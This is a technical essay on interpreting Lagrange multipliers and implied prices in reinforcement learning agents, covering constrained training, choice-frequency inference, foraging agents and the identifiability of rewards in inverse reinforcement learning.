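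The last column is for a factory that must use the same method every day. Under any cap from 1 up to just below 5 it can only produce cleanly and earn 4, and at 5 its reward jumps to 10. At a cap of 3, a slightly looser cap is worth nothing to this factory, while two more units of cap are worth 6. The multiplier of 1.5 matches neither figure. (A factory that kept a calendar could comply without tossing coins, by alternating the two methods.)

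Rawat finds a similar gap in the engine example after capping how often the policy may replace the engine. Under the cap, the best deterministic policy never replaces the engine and returns 3.45, while the best policy overall replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41 and returns 4.67.

### What an average cap leaves open

A cap on expected cost is looser than a limit that holds in every run. Suppose the seller with three days may sell one unit on average instead of at most one. The best policy then accepts any price above 2/3 each day. It sells one unit per run on average, but two or more in 26% of runs, and earns 0.833 instead of 0.695. The multiplier equals the cut-off price, 0.667. It differs from every shadow price in the seller's original problem because it applies to a different limit.

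This looseness matters when the limit is for safety. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) study methods for training several agents under shared limits, such as buildings that must together keep a power network's voltage within bounds. They show that the usual penalty controls only a discounted average, so it bounds neither the probability nor the severity of a violation, as with the factory that averages 3 but emits 5 on half its days.

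They propose changing what the penalty measures. If the cost is 1 on any day when emissions exceed 3, and 0 otherwise, a cap of 0.25 limits violations to a quarter of days. The factory then earns 5.5 and the multiplier is 6, or 0.06 per percentage point of permitted violations. The same factory therefore has a multiplier of 1.5 under one cap and 6 under the other, so readers can't interpret either number unless the analyst states which quantity the cap limits.

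### How training adjusts the multiplier

Training alternates between improving the policy for the penalised reward and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - q)\}$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the measured cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the measured cost is above the cap and falls while that cost is below it.

If the factory starts at $\lambda = 0$ with a cap of 3, a step size of 0.1, and an agent that always picks the better-scoring method, the agent first chooses dirty production. This exceeds the cap by 2, so the multiplier rises by 0.2 at each update until it reaches 1.6. Clean production then scores better, emissions drop to 1, and the multiplier falls back to 1.4. It then alternates between 1.4 and 1.6 forever. Its average is the correct 1.5, and the policies average out to the correct mix, but the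 policy the engineers save at the end is either entirely dirty or entirely clean. Smaller steps make the multiplier swing less, but the saved policy still uses only one method.

An agent that randomises for other reasons can settle, but perhaps at the wrong shadow price. With a cap of 4 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the multiplier settles at 1.23 instead of 1.5. Loosening the cap moves the factory towards pure dirty production, which reduces its entropy bonus, and the multiplier includes that loss.

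The critic causes trouble as well. Each update of the multiplier changes the penalised reward, so a critic trained on that reward goes out of date. Tabas and colleagues use the fact that, for a fixed policy, the penalised value is a straight-line function of the multiplier:

$$V_\lambda(s) = V_r(s) - \lambda V_c(s)$$

An algorithm that estimates the reward part $V_r$ and the cost part $V_c$ separately can recombine them whenever the multiplier changes. Separate estimates also help an analyst estimate a resource's value from the critic. The slope of $V_r$ gives the resource's worth in reward, while the slope of $V_\lambda$ gives that worth minus the penalties that the extra resource leads to.

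### A factory with a carbon budget

Rawat tested the procedure on a simulated factory small enough to solve exactly. The factory holds up to eight units of stock, faces demand that switches between high and low, and makes up to three units a day. Each unit sells for 10. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while making it with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The emissions budget is a discounted total of 31.35 tons, which is 30% of what the best policy would emit without a limit.

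The linear programme gives a true price of 1.20 per ton. Clean energy costs 3 more per unit and saves 2.5 tons, so the price is 3/2.5 = 1.20. The learning agent used Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. The Q-learning figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Return | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
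| Q-learning with a multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |
| Q-learning without a limit | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |

The optimal policy randomises between dirty and clean energy in one state, while the learned policy is deterministic. The multiplier rose from zero and settled near 1.40 with almost no overshoot. Its standard error across runs rounds to 0.00, so random variation between runs does not explain the gap between 1.40 and 1.20.

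The learned price does not fit the learned behaviour either. Above 1.20 per ton, clean energy is better than dirty energy for every unit in every state, so an agent that maximised reward minus 1.40 per ton would never use dirty energy. Without a limit, the best policy emits about 104.5 tons, which corresponds to about 35 units made with dirty energy. Making the same output with clean energy would emit about 17 tons. The learned policies averaged 28.44 tons, so at least some of them still used dirty energy at a price that should have ruled it out.

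Emissions also varied widely between runs. A standard error of 3.60 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 11, so some policies probably exceeded the budget even though the average stayed under it.

The shortfall of 8.0 in return is less worrying. At the true price, the 2.91 tons of unused budget account for at least 3.5 of it. Rawat also notes that the test runs stop after 100 steps, which cuts the measured return by one or two per cent, or another 2 to 4. The rest is well within the standard error of 4.0. So the procedure produced policies that earned nearly the best return on average, and a price that was 17% too high.

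### Prices for shelf space and tokens

A retailer's products share limited storage space and staff to unload deliveries. The retailer can plan each product separately if it charges each one for the capacity used, and the right charge keeps total use within the limit. Retailers commonly set these charges by simulating the weeks ahead. With a learned buying policy, the simulation would require forecasts of all the policy's inputs, including customer arrivals, costs and prices.

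In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024), Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues at Amazon train a network to forecast the charges directly. Amazon has only one history of its capacity limits, so they sample many plausible ones. For each, they run the buying policy and search for the charges that keep it within the limits. The network learns to predict these charges from the current state and the coming limits. They repeat the process on the states that the network's own forecasts lead to, because its early errors would otherwise lead to states it was not trained on. In tests on historical data, the forecast charges and a learned buying policy together beat standard methods on both reward and compliance with the limits, by up to 50% in some cases.

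The simplest version of this search holds the buying policy fixed, so it finds the charge that keeps that buyer within the limit. That charge can differ from the value of more space. If the factory's managers treated every charge as half its stated size, a regulator would have to charge 3 to bring average emissions down to 3, although a looser cap would be worth only 1.5 to the best policy.

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that searches a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and passes selected facts to a language model. Three agents decide which links to add, which paths to follow and which text to keep. Training maintains separate multipliers for graph edits, interaction steps (a stand-in for delay) and tokens. Zhao and colleagues prove that, "under standard regularity", each optimal multiplier is the shadow price of its resource, equal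 to the gain in accuracy from one more unit.

The measurements give little reason to read the learned multipliers as shadow prices. In a test with a delay budget of 0.7, the average delay was 0.738, and the system met its limits only 34% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a version without multipliers. The learned multipliers had reached only 0.004. The update rule keeps raising a multiplier while its cost exceeds the budget, so training had probably stopped long before the multipliers settled. The system still answered 87.3% of two-step questions about films exactly right, compared with 78.0% for the best rival.

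### What remains after training

The multiplier is used only during training, so deleting it afterwards doesn't change how the agent acts. An analyst can't work it out from the policy alone, because a factory policy that always produces cleanly could have been trained under a multiplier of 2 or 200, or under a ban on dirty production. A frozen policy that doesn't take the cap as an input can't respond if the cap is loosened after training. The own-policy marginal value of a looser cap is therefore zero, even when the optimal marginal value is 1.5.

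Some policies take prices or budgets as inputs. Eisenach and colleagues' buying policy receives the charges as part of its state, and operators of CLAUSE can set either prices or hard budgets for each question without retraining. Changing these inputs shows how the agent responds to a price, but the size of the price is no evidence of what the agent values, because the operator supplies it.

An analyst can re-estimate the worth of a cap by retraining at nearby caps and comparing the returns. For the best factory, caps of 2.9 and 3.1 give average rewards of 6.85 and 7.15, a slope of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Rawat checked the engine's multiplier of 6.0909 in the same way, solving exactly at slightly different budgets, and the slope matched.

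Estimates from learning agents are much noisier. Suppose someone retrained the carbon factory ten times at a budget 10% lower and ten times at one 10% higher, with the same spread between runs. The expected difference in return is 7.5, with a standard error of 5.7. The estimated price would be 1.20 ± 0.90, and reducing that error to 0.10 would take about 800 runs at each budget. A wider gap between budgets helps, as a wider step did with the rippled critic. With budgets of 20 and 80 tons, ten runs at each would reduce the error to about 0.10. The price hardly changes over that range, since removing the limit adds 1.18 of return per extra ton.

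Retraining also measures what the training procedure can achieve, which may fall short of the optimum. If the procedure produces only deterministic policies, the simple factory earns 4 under caps of both 2.9 and 3.1, so the estimated price is zero. That price is correct for someone who intends to keep using the procedure. The analyst should also record the actual emissions at each cap, since agents that leave different amounts of the cap unused will distort the comparison.

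### Does the price depend on how the problem is written?

Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2022), in *Shadow Prices and Optimal Cost in Economic Applications*, argue that a ratio of two multipliers is an arbitrary number. Economists use such ratios to express one shadow price in units of another good, as when they calculate the social cost of carbon in the DICE model of climate and the economy.

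The paper's example is a warehouse that sells apples over two periods. The manager chooses how much pesticide to apply and how much fruit to hold back. Untreated fruit breeds flies, which spoil fruit. At the best plan, using pesticide to remove the last unit of flies means giving up exactly 1.000 units of apples. The paper then computes the price of flies as the multiplier on the equation for first-period flies divided by the multiplier on first-period sales. Four ways of writing the problem have the same solution but give four different ratios.

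The differences come from how the second-period equations express the share of fruit that survives the first period. This share equals both the share treated with pesticide and one minus the number of flies. The two expressions are equal at every possible plan, so the equations can use either. But a multiplier measures the effect of adding flies to a single equation, so the extra flies affect the second period only if its equations include the number of flies.

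| What the extra first-period flies do | Price of flies |
|---|---|
| Spoil fruit for sale now | 0.794 |
| Spoil fruit for sale now, and reduce second-period flies | 0.767 |
| Spoil fruit for sale now and fruit held back | 1.027 |
| Spoil both, and reduce second-period flies because less fruit is left to breed them | 1.000 |

Only the last row describes what flies would actually do in this warehouse, and it gives the true cost. Khabarov and colleagues explain that each version changes a different problem, yet they conclude that the ratio is of no use in applications. That conclusion is too strong, because each of the four ratios is correct for its own problem, even though nobody would need to solve three of those problems. Their example does show that a solver's multiplier can't be trusted until someone has checked what the extra unit changes and what it leaves fixed.

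For a single cap the check is simple, but the multiplier depends on the units. If the regulator writes the factory's limit as "average emissions squared must not exceed 9", the multiplier is 0.25 instead of 1.5, because one unit on the squared scale is a sixth of a unit of emissions. In the carbon experiment, stating the budget as a daily average instead of a discounted total would multiply the price by 20. Neither change affects the value of any particular loosening of the limit.

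Multipliers are harder to interpret when limits overlap. If two agencies each cap the factory's emissions at 3, any two multipliers that add up to 1.5 are valid. Loosening only one cap gains nothing, while loosening both gains 1.5 per unit. CLAUSE has a milder version of this problem, since every edit to the graph also counts as an interaction step. If both limits bind, raising the edit limit may gain little without also raising the step limit.

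## Prices implied by an agent's choices

After training, the multiplier has no further effect and many agents run without their critic, but a researcher can still find an implied price from the agent's choices. This price is the offer at which the agent switches from keeping a unit to giving it up. The switch is simple to find when the policy always takes the same action in the same state, but if the policy randomises, the researcher also has to know why, because the same choice frequencies can come from a large difference in value, a small one, or none.

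### Varying an offer until the action changes

On the first day with two units, the optimal seller accepts any price of at least 0.375. A researcher who doesn't know this threshold might try offers in steps of 0.1. The seller refuses 0.3 and accepts 0.4, which shows only that the threshold lies between them. The researcher can narrow this range by returning the seller to the same state before each new offer, starting with 0.35 and then repeatedly offering the midpoint of whichever half contains the threshold. Ten such offers narrow the range from 0.1 to 0.0001. The state has to be the same each time because the same seller with two units on the second day accepts any price.

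The test assumes that the offer is a numeraire, meaning that its reward is known and changing it changes nothing else that matters to the agent. Market prices can violate this assumption. Suppose a seller can sell one unit today or tomorrow, and tomorrow's price is on average 1.5 times today's, minus 0.25. If today's offer is 0.7, waiting brings 0.8 on average, so the seller should refuse. If the offer is 0.4, waiting brings 0.35 on average, so the seller should accept. The seller accepts low offers and refuses high ones because today's offer also predicts tomorrow's price.

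The test also assumes a monotonic response, meaning that an agent that accepts one offer accepts every higher one. An optimal seller facing independent prices does this, but a neural network may not. For example, a trained seller might accept every offer from 0.375 up except those between 0.45 and 0.55. A search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5 first, get a refusal, look only at higher offers, and settle on 0.55 instead of 0.375. A coarse sweep over the whole range before the search would probably reveal the gap.

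### A payment rule that inverts a trained policy

*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses an implied price to charge customers. A provider with limited capacity, such as a computing cluster, accepts or rejects each task as it arrives. Each task's owner reports its value, duration and resource needs. If the task is accepted, the owner pays the implied price of the capacity it uses, which is the lowest reported value at which the learned rule would have accepted the task, with everything else held fixed.

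The network has no formula for this price, so the researchers find it numerically. They evaluate the network's score for accepting over rejecting at different reported values until a rejected value and an accepted one are only a millionth of a unit apart. They built the network so that a higher reported value can never lower the score, whatever the network's weights, and they switch exploration off before deployment, so both assumptions of the offer test hold by design. They also show that a simple repair guarantees a monotonic response in a linear rule but not in a general network.

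The implied price depends on the state. In one simulation, low-value tasks need only resource 1, while high-value tasks need resources 1 and 2 together. When resource 2 is busy, the best decision is to accept a low-value task worth 6, because no high-value task could use resource 1 at that moment. The implied price of resource 1 is therefore below 6. When resource 2 is free, it is often better to reject the same task, which implies a price above 6.

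In this simulation, the learned rule reached 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value of completed tasks, compared with 93.8% for a linear rule. The payments differed far more, at over 94% of the value served under the learned rule and about a third under the linear rule. Payments under another monotonic network were also only about a third of the value served, although its performance was close to the best.

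The likely reason is that every valuable task in the simulation is worth exactly 24. A rule that accepts these tasks at a value of 5 or more and a rule that accepts them at 23 or more lead to identical decisions, so training does little to favor either one, but the customer pays 5 under the first rule and 23 under the second. Testing a policy with finely spaced offers measures its switching point precisely, even when training did little to determine that point.

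Dehghan and colleagues prove that, under the payment rule, honest reporting is each owner's best strategy whatever the network's weights, even if the network is untrained. Honest reporting is therefore no evidence that the prices reflect what the capacity is worth.

### Prices from choice frequencies

Many trained policies output probabilities. A common form is the softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature. With two actions, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference in value divided by the temperature. If the two-unit seller chooses this way on the first day, with a temperature of 0.1 and optimal play afterwards, then

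$$\ln \frac{P(\text{sell})}{P(\text{wait})} = \frac{p - 0.375}{0.1}$$

The agent sells 78% of the time at an offer of 0.5 and 90% of the time at 0.6. A researcher who knows neither the price nor the temperature can recover both from these two frequencies. The log-odds of selling are 1.25 and 2.25. They rise by 1 when the offer rises by 0.1, so the temperature is 0.1. The implied price is the offer at which the log-odds are zero, which is 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.375.

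A researcher with access to the network can read the choice probabilities directly. Anyone else has to estimate them by counting choices, and the precision of the estimated price then depends on which offers are tested. With 100 trials per offer, the standard error is about 0.07 for offers of 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.017 for offers of 0.25 and 0.5, which lie on either side of the price. A third offer also lets the researcher test whether the choices follow a softmax, because the three log-odds should then lie on a straight line.

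Without a numeraire, an agent's choices reveal only the ratios of differences in value. Suppose an agent follows a softmax and prefers A to B with log-odds of 2, and B to C with log-odds of 1. The gap in value between A and B is then twice the gap between B and C. The gaps could be 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, or 20 and 10 at a temperature of 10, and further choices among the three objects would not show which.

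If the agents trade, another good can serve as the unit of price. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simulated market that learned to produce goods, barter them and consume the ones they preferred. Prices moved with supply and demand, mostly as textbook economics predicts, and in some settings goods were cheaper where they were abundant. Some agents then learned to carry goods from regions where they were cheap to regions where they were expensive. Converting these prices to reward would require knowing how much reward at least one of the goods is worth.

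### Why the agent randomises

Suppose a seller prefers to sell at 0.375 or above, but 10% of the time chooses between selling and waiting by tossing a coin. Overall, it takes its preferred action 95% of the time, so the log-odds of that action are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, regardless of the stakes.

| Offer | Softmax seller sells | Log-odds | Seller with 10% random actions sells | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
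| 0.3 | 32% | −0.75 | 5% | −2.94 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.25 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.25 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 2.25 | 95% | 2.94 |

The softmax formula does not work for the second seller. Offers of 0.5 and 0.6 give an infinite temperature. Offers of 0.3 and 0.6 give a price of 0.45, but offers of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.3, because the formula returns the midpoint of any two offers on opposite sides of the true price. The right method for this seller is the one for a deterministic policy, which is to find the offer where the more frequent action changes.

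Random actions of this kind are exploration noise, which engineers add so that the agent tries actions it would otherwise avoid. They usually remove the noise before deployment, but it can still affect the implied price. Dehghan and colleagues trained their rule with a version of SARSA, a method that estimates returns under the exploring policy, including its random actions. If the two-unit seller learned this way with 10% random actions, its estimates would include the opportunities wasted by random actions on later days. It would therefore switch at 0.35 instead of 0.375, even after the noise was turned off.

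An entropy bonus, by contrast, does produce a softmax, but over values that include future bonuses. For example, if a seller with one unit and two days left sells today, it has no decision to make tomorrow and so earns no bonus then. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the seller is equally likely to sell or wait at an offer of 0.508, close to the 0.5 that the unit would fetch tomorrow. With a weight of 1, that offer rises to 0.98, nearly half of which is the value of being able to randomise tomorrow.

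In games, agents may randomise to be unpredictable, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a courier chooses between two roads while a robber waits on one of them. A delivery earns 3 by road A and 1 by road B, a robbed courier earns nothing, and the robber gains whatever the courier loses. In equilibrium, the courier takes road A a quarter of the time, the robber waits there three quarters of the time, and both roads earn the courier 0.75 on average. If the reward for road A rises to 9, the courier takes it a tenth of the time. Reading these frequencies as a softmax over the roads' values would lead to the false conclusions that road A is worth less than road B and that raising its reward lowers its value.

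A constraint can also force an agent to randomise. Under an emissions cap of 3, the factory's best policy used dirty production on half of all days. If the reward for a dirty day rises from 10 to 11, that share stays at one half, even though the value of loosening the cap rises from 1.5 to 1.75 per unit. The cap sets the frequencies, so the size of the preference can't be inferred from them. However, if the best policy mixes the two methods, the price must be the emissions charge at which they are equally good.

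### Preferences between objects in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, apply the softmax reading to trained agents on a large scale. They used PPO to train each agent to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 agents, 12 learned a single goal and 96 learned two in sequence.

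The researchers then placed two objects at a time in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs. They fitted a score for each object to the results with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an agent's choices follow a softmax over stable values, scores fitted to some pairs should predict its choices in the others.

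The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 trained with a decoy object in the maze. The result is evidence of a fairly consistent ranking, even among objects the agent was never rewarded for during training.

The scores are not in units of reward. Brown and Young fix the zero point by giving a score of 0 to the outcome in which the agent reaches neither object before time runs out, but this doesn't fix the scale. The scores also combine randomness in the agent's choices with random variation between mazes. For example, an agent that never randomises might pick the cross unless the other object is more than three steps nearer. If the difference between the two distances follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of four steps, this agent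 picks the cross in 77% of mazes. The softmax formula would then yield a temperature even though the policy is deterministic.

Distance could serve as the missing numeraire, since each step carried a penalty of 0.1 in training. A researcher could move the cross farther away until the agent chose the other object. Ignoring discounting, an agent that switches when the cross is five steps farther away than the other object acts as if the cross were worth 0.5 more. This would work only if the agent had learned to treat steps as a penalty in mazes with two objects, which the researcher could check by testing whether its choices change steadily with distance.

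Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on crosses did. Earlier training could also weaken the preference learned later. An agent that had first learned to pursue a red object of another shape came to prefer red more strongly after training on red crosses, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses.

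To measure how much the history matters, the researchers fitted a model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals. It got the direction right in 87.7% of cases, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the goals and 77.3% for one that used only the final goal. They trained each agent only once, with one network design and one algorithm, so the strength of these effects may differ in other runs or setups.

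The reward used at the end of training isn't enough to predict what an agent will give up for an object. The second stage of training gave no reward for blue diamonds, but some agents still chose blue objects and diamonds over other objects.

### Keys with nothing to open

The keys-and-chests agent shows the same gap for a resource. Its surplus keys were worth nothing, so their implied price should have been zero, but the agent collected them anyway. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how much the agent would give up for a surplus key.

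Discounting gives a rough lower bound on the price an agent places on a surplus key. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step detour to collect the key before opening the last chest reduces the chest's discounted value by about 10%. An agent that takes the detour acts as if the key were worth at least a tenth of a chest. Lengthening the detour until the agent goes straight to the chest would give the price, and repeating the test with different numbers of chests would show whether the price changes with the key's usefulness.

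The agent occasionally gave up the whole reward for a chest, not just a few steps, to pursue keys it already held. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and in these episodes the agent spent the remaining time trying to reach the icons, which it could not collect, while a chest stayed closed.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured this goal because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards, and collecting them worked well when chests were plentiful. But the agent might instead value keys only for opening chests and mistakenly act as if more chests were still to come. The observed detours fit both explanations. Testing the agent on levels with no chests would help to separate them, if it can detect that there are none.

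### When to leave a patch

Some tasks vary the offer on their own. An animal feeding in a berry patch finds less and less as it stays, and at some point it leaves for a fresh patch. The rate at which it was still finding food when it left is the price it put on its time. Biologists compare this with the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. If $G(n)$ is the food collected in $n$ steps and travel to the next patch takes $t$ steps, the average intake per step is $G(n)/(t+n)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best time to leave, $n^*$:

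$$G'(n^*) = \frac{G(n^*)}{t + n^*}$$

The animal should leave when the patch yields no more per step than the environment does on average. That average yield is the opportunity cost of a step, just as 0.375 is the opportunity cost of the seller's second unit.

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. On its $n$th step in a patch, an agent earned a reward of $\frac{1}{30}e^{-0.01n}$, and entering one patch refilled the other. The patches darkened as their rewards shrank, so the agents could see the current reward without having to estimate it.

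On average, the agents left the patch at step 121.7, when it still yielded a reward of about 0.0099 per step. This was 15.8 steps later than optimal under the theorem, given their average reward, which corresponds to a price of about 0.0116 per step. The agents therefore undervalued each step of their time by about 15%.

The theorem ignores discounting, though, and these agents learned to discount. Leaving a patch means travelling without reward before reaching a fresh one, and discounting lowers the value of the rewards that follow this delay. Wispinski and colleagues corrected for this by simulating two choices at each point, leaving at once or staying one more step, and finding where the discounted returns were equal. By this standard, the agents overstayed by only 0.9 steps (standard error 2.8). The researchers could account for impatience because they had set the discount factors themselves,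 whereas in the earlier example there was no way to distinguish the impatient seller from the mistaken one by their choices alone.

The agents' price of time moved in the right direction when circumstances changed, unlike their price of surplus keys. For every extra metre between the patches, they stayed about 9.6 steps longer, which lowers the implied price of a step by about 9%. The price should fall with distance because an average step earns less when patches are farther apart.

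Leaving times also varied between visits at the same distance. The agents drew their movements from probability distributions, but this may not explain all of the variation. The researchers examined one agent closely and found that the activity of some units in its memory network rose faster after it entered a patch when the visit ended early. Two visits can therefore look identical from outside while the agent's memory differs. Fitting a temperature to the leaving times would treat this difference as randomness.

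*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos et al., 2025) compared two learning algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the task. DreamerV2 learns a model that predicts what will happen next and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model, while PPO learns without one. The paper's formula gives an optimal stay in each patch of about 24 steps when the patches are closest together and 40 when they are farthest apart. The DreamerV2 agent stayed for close to the optimal time at all four distances. The PPO agent stayed far too long at every distance, and its stays were longest when the patches were closest together.

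Fonseca and colleagues credit the learned model for the difference. But a model can't be necessary, because the agents of Wispinski and colleagues had no such model and still left at nearly the right time once discounting was taken into account. Fonseca and colleagues also didn't tune either algorithm or adjust the theorem for discounting.

Their maps of the agents' paths show the PPO agent wandering and taking roundabout routes between patches, so it may instead have left late because it was bad at getting to the next patch. An implied price is valid only if the agent could have taken the alternative it passed up. If the agent stays because it can't find its way out, its late departure is weak evidence of how it values its time.

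## Rewards inferred from a policy

An indifference test measures the rate at which an agent would make one trade in one state. A researcher who knew the reward function behind the agent's choices could predict its trades in every state, and perhaps in new environments. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such a function from a policy or from observed behaviour. However, many reward functions lead to the same policy while assigning very different values to the same resource. Even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though some further experiments and assumptions do.

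Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller is enough to recover the cost function it minimises. They explain that any reward that reproduces an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment. But decision rules change when circumstances change, as the economist Robert Lucas argued about regulation, and only the actual reward is a safe basis for predicting the new rule.

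### What a deterministic policy reveals

Suppose an agent always takes action $a^*$ in state $s$. If the agent is optimal, its behaviour in that state implies only that $Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies these inequalities in every state, because every action is then optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else also satisfies them, as does the same reward multiplied by 1,000.

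Varied offers can narrow such inequalities down to a price if there is a numeraire. The early algorithms had none, so they needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell's method from 2000, for example, picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a definite reward, but the agent's behaviour gives no evidence for that reward over the others that satisfy the inequalities.

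### Potential shaping

Suppose an accountant enters each of the seller's two units in the books at 0.3. A sale at price $p$ then counts as a profit of $p - 0.3$, and each unit left after the third day counts as a loss of 0.3. Since each unit reduces book profit by 0.3 whether or not it sells, total book profit is always revenue minus 0.6, and the same policy maximises both.

The value of stock, however, depends on whether the reward is revenue or book profit. On the first evening, the second of two units adds 0.375 to future revenue but only 0.075 to future book profit. A seller maximizing book profit still accepts any price of 0.375 or more, because selling at 0.375 now books a profit of 0.075, the same amount the unit would add if kept.

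This is an example of potential shaping. An engineer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The accountant's potential is 0.3 per unit in stock, and 0 once the selling season is over. Along any run the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's value function therefore changes from $V(s)$ to $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

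Suppose engineers train one seller on revenue and another on book profit, and both learn perfectly. The sellers behave identically, so the price implied by their offers is 0.375 for both. But the critic's value for the second unit is 0.375 for the seller trained on revenue and 0.075 for the one trained on book profit, and each value is correct for the reward used in training.

### Why the policy leaves the worth of states open

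Deterministic policies hide how much better one action is than another. A policy that randomises in a known way reveals it, so the best case for inferring rewards from behaviour starts from three generous premises:

1. The analyst knows the policy exactly. That means the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of every action in every state, and all of these are above zero.
2. The analyst also knows the environment's dynamics, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the temperature $\tau$.
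3. The policy is the best possible one for the reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$.

The third premise makes the policy a softmax over action values that include future bonuses:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the action's advantage, so the policy reveals the advantage of every action. But an action's value combines its immediate reward with the worth of where it leads, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

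$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The analyst doesn't know $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ substituted for $V$ in the formula, the observed policy is optimal under the resulting reward $r$, and $v$ is its value function.

The proof uses the fact that, with an entropy bonus, the value of a state is $\tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. If $v$ gives the value of the next state, the reward formula makes $Q(s,a)$ equal to $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the value of the present state is then $v(s)$. The value equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so $v$ is the only value function the reward can have.

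Counting also shows that a policy doesn't fully determine the reward. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy has only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for the value of each state.

Cao and colleagues show that, under the three premises, any two rewards that fit the policy differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. The policy alone therefore cannot identify a shadow price, because the marginal value of a resource is a difference between the values of two states, and the policy does not constrain that difference.

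### One choice with many explanations

An agent stands at a fork. It takes the left road to a place H 80% of the time and the right road to a place L 20% of the time. From either place, its only move is back to the fork. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The log-odds of going to H are $\ln 4 = 1.386$, so

$$\big[r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right})\big] + 0.9\,\big[V(H) - V(L)\big] = 1.386$$

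| Explanation | Extra reward for taking the left road | Extra worth of being at H |
|---|---|---|
| The left road is pleasant | 1.386 | 0 |
| H is a better place | 0 | 1.540 |
| The left road is hard going, but H is much better | −7.614 | 10 |
| The left road is very pleasant, but H is worse | 5.886 | −5 |

All four rows give exactly the same policy. If H and L differ only in that the agent has one more unit of fuel at H, that unit could be worth 10, 1.540, 0 or −5.

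Software for inverse reinforcement learning usually returns one reward, which can hide this choice. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy method in effect treats the value function as constant, and so assumes that the agent considers only the next reward. Applied to the fork, the method attributes the whole 1.386 to the road. If an analyst then concluded that the agent doesn't care about fuel, that conclusion would come from the method's assumption.

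### Changing the discount factor or the environment

Suppose engineers retrain the agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5, and the new agent goes to H 75% of the time. Its log-odds are $\ln 3 = 1.099$, which gives a second equation with 0.5 in place of 0.9. The extra worth of H is the same in both equations because H and L both lead straight back to the fork. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that 0.4 times the extra worth of H is 0.288. H is therefore worth 0.719 more than L, and the left road earns 0.739 more than the right.

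Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two agents' policies together determine their shared reward, up to an additive constant, if the agents have different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. The constant can't be recovered because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a policy.

The two cases also have to differ enough for the equations to be stable. If the analyst estimates each frequency at the fork from 1,000 choices, the standard error of the extra worth of H is about 0.27. If the discount factors were instead 0.9 and 0.89, it would be about 11.

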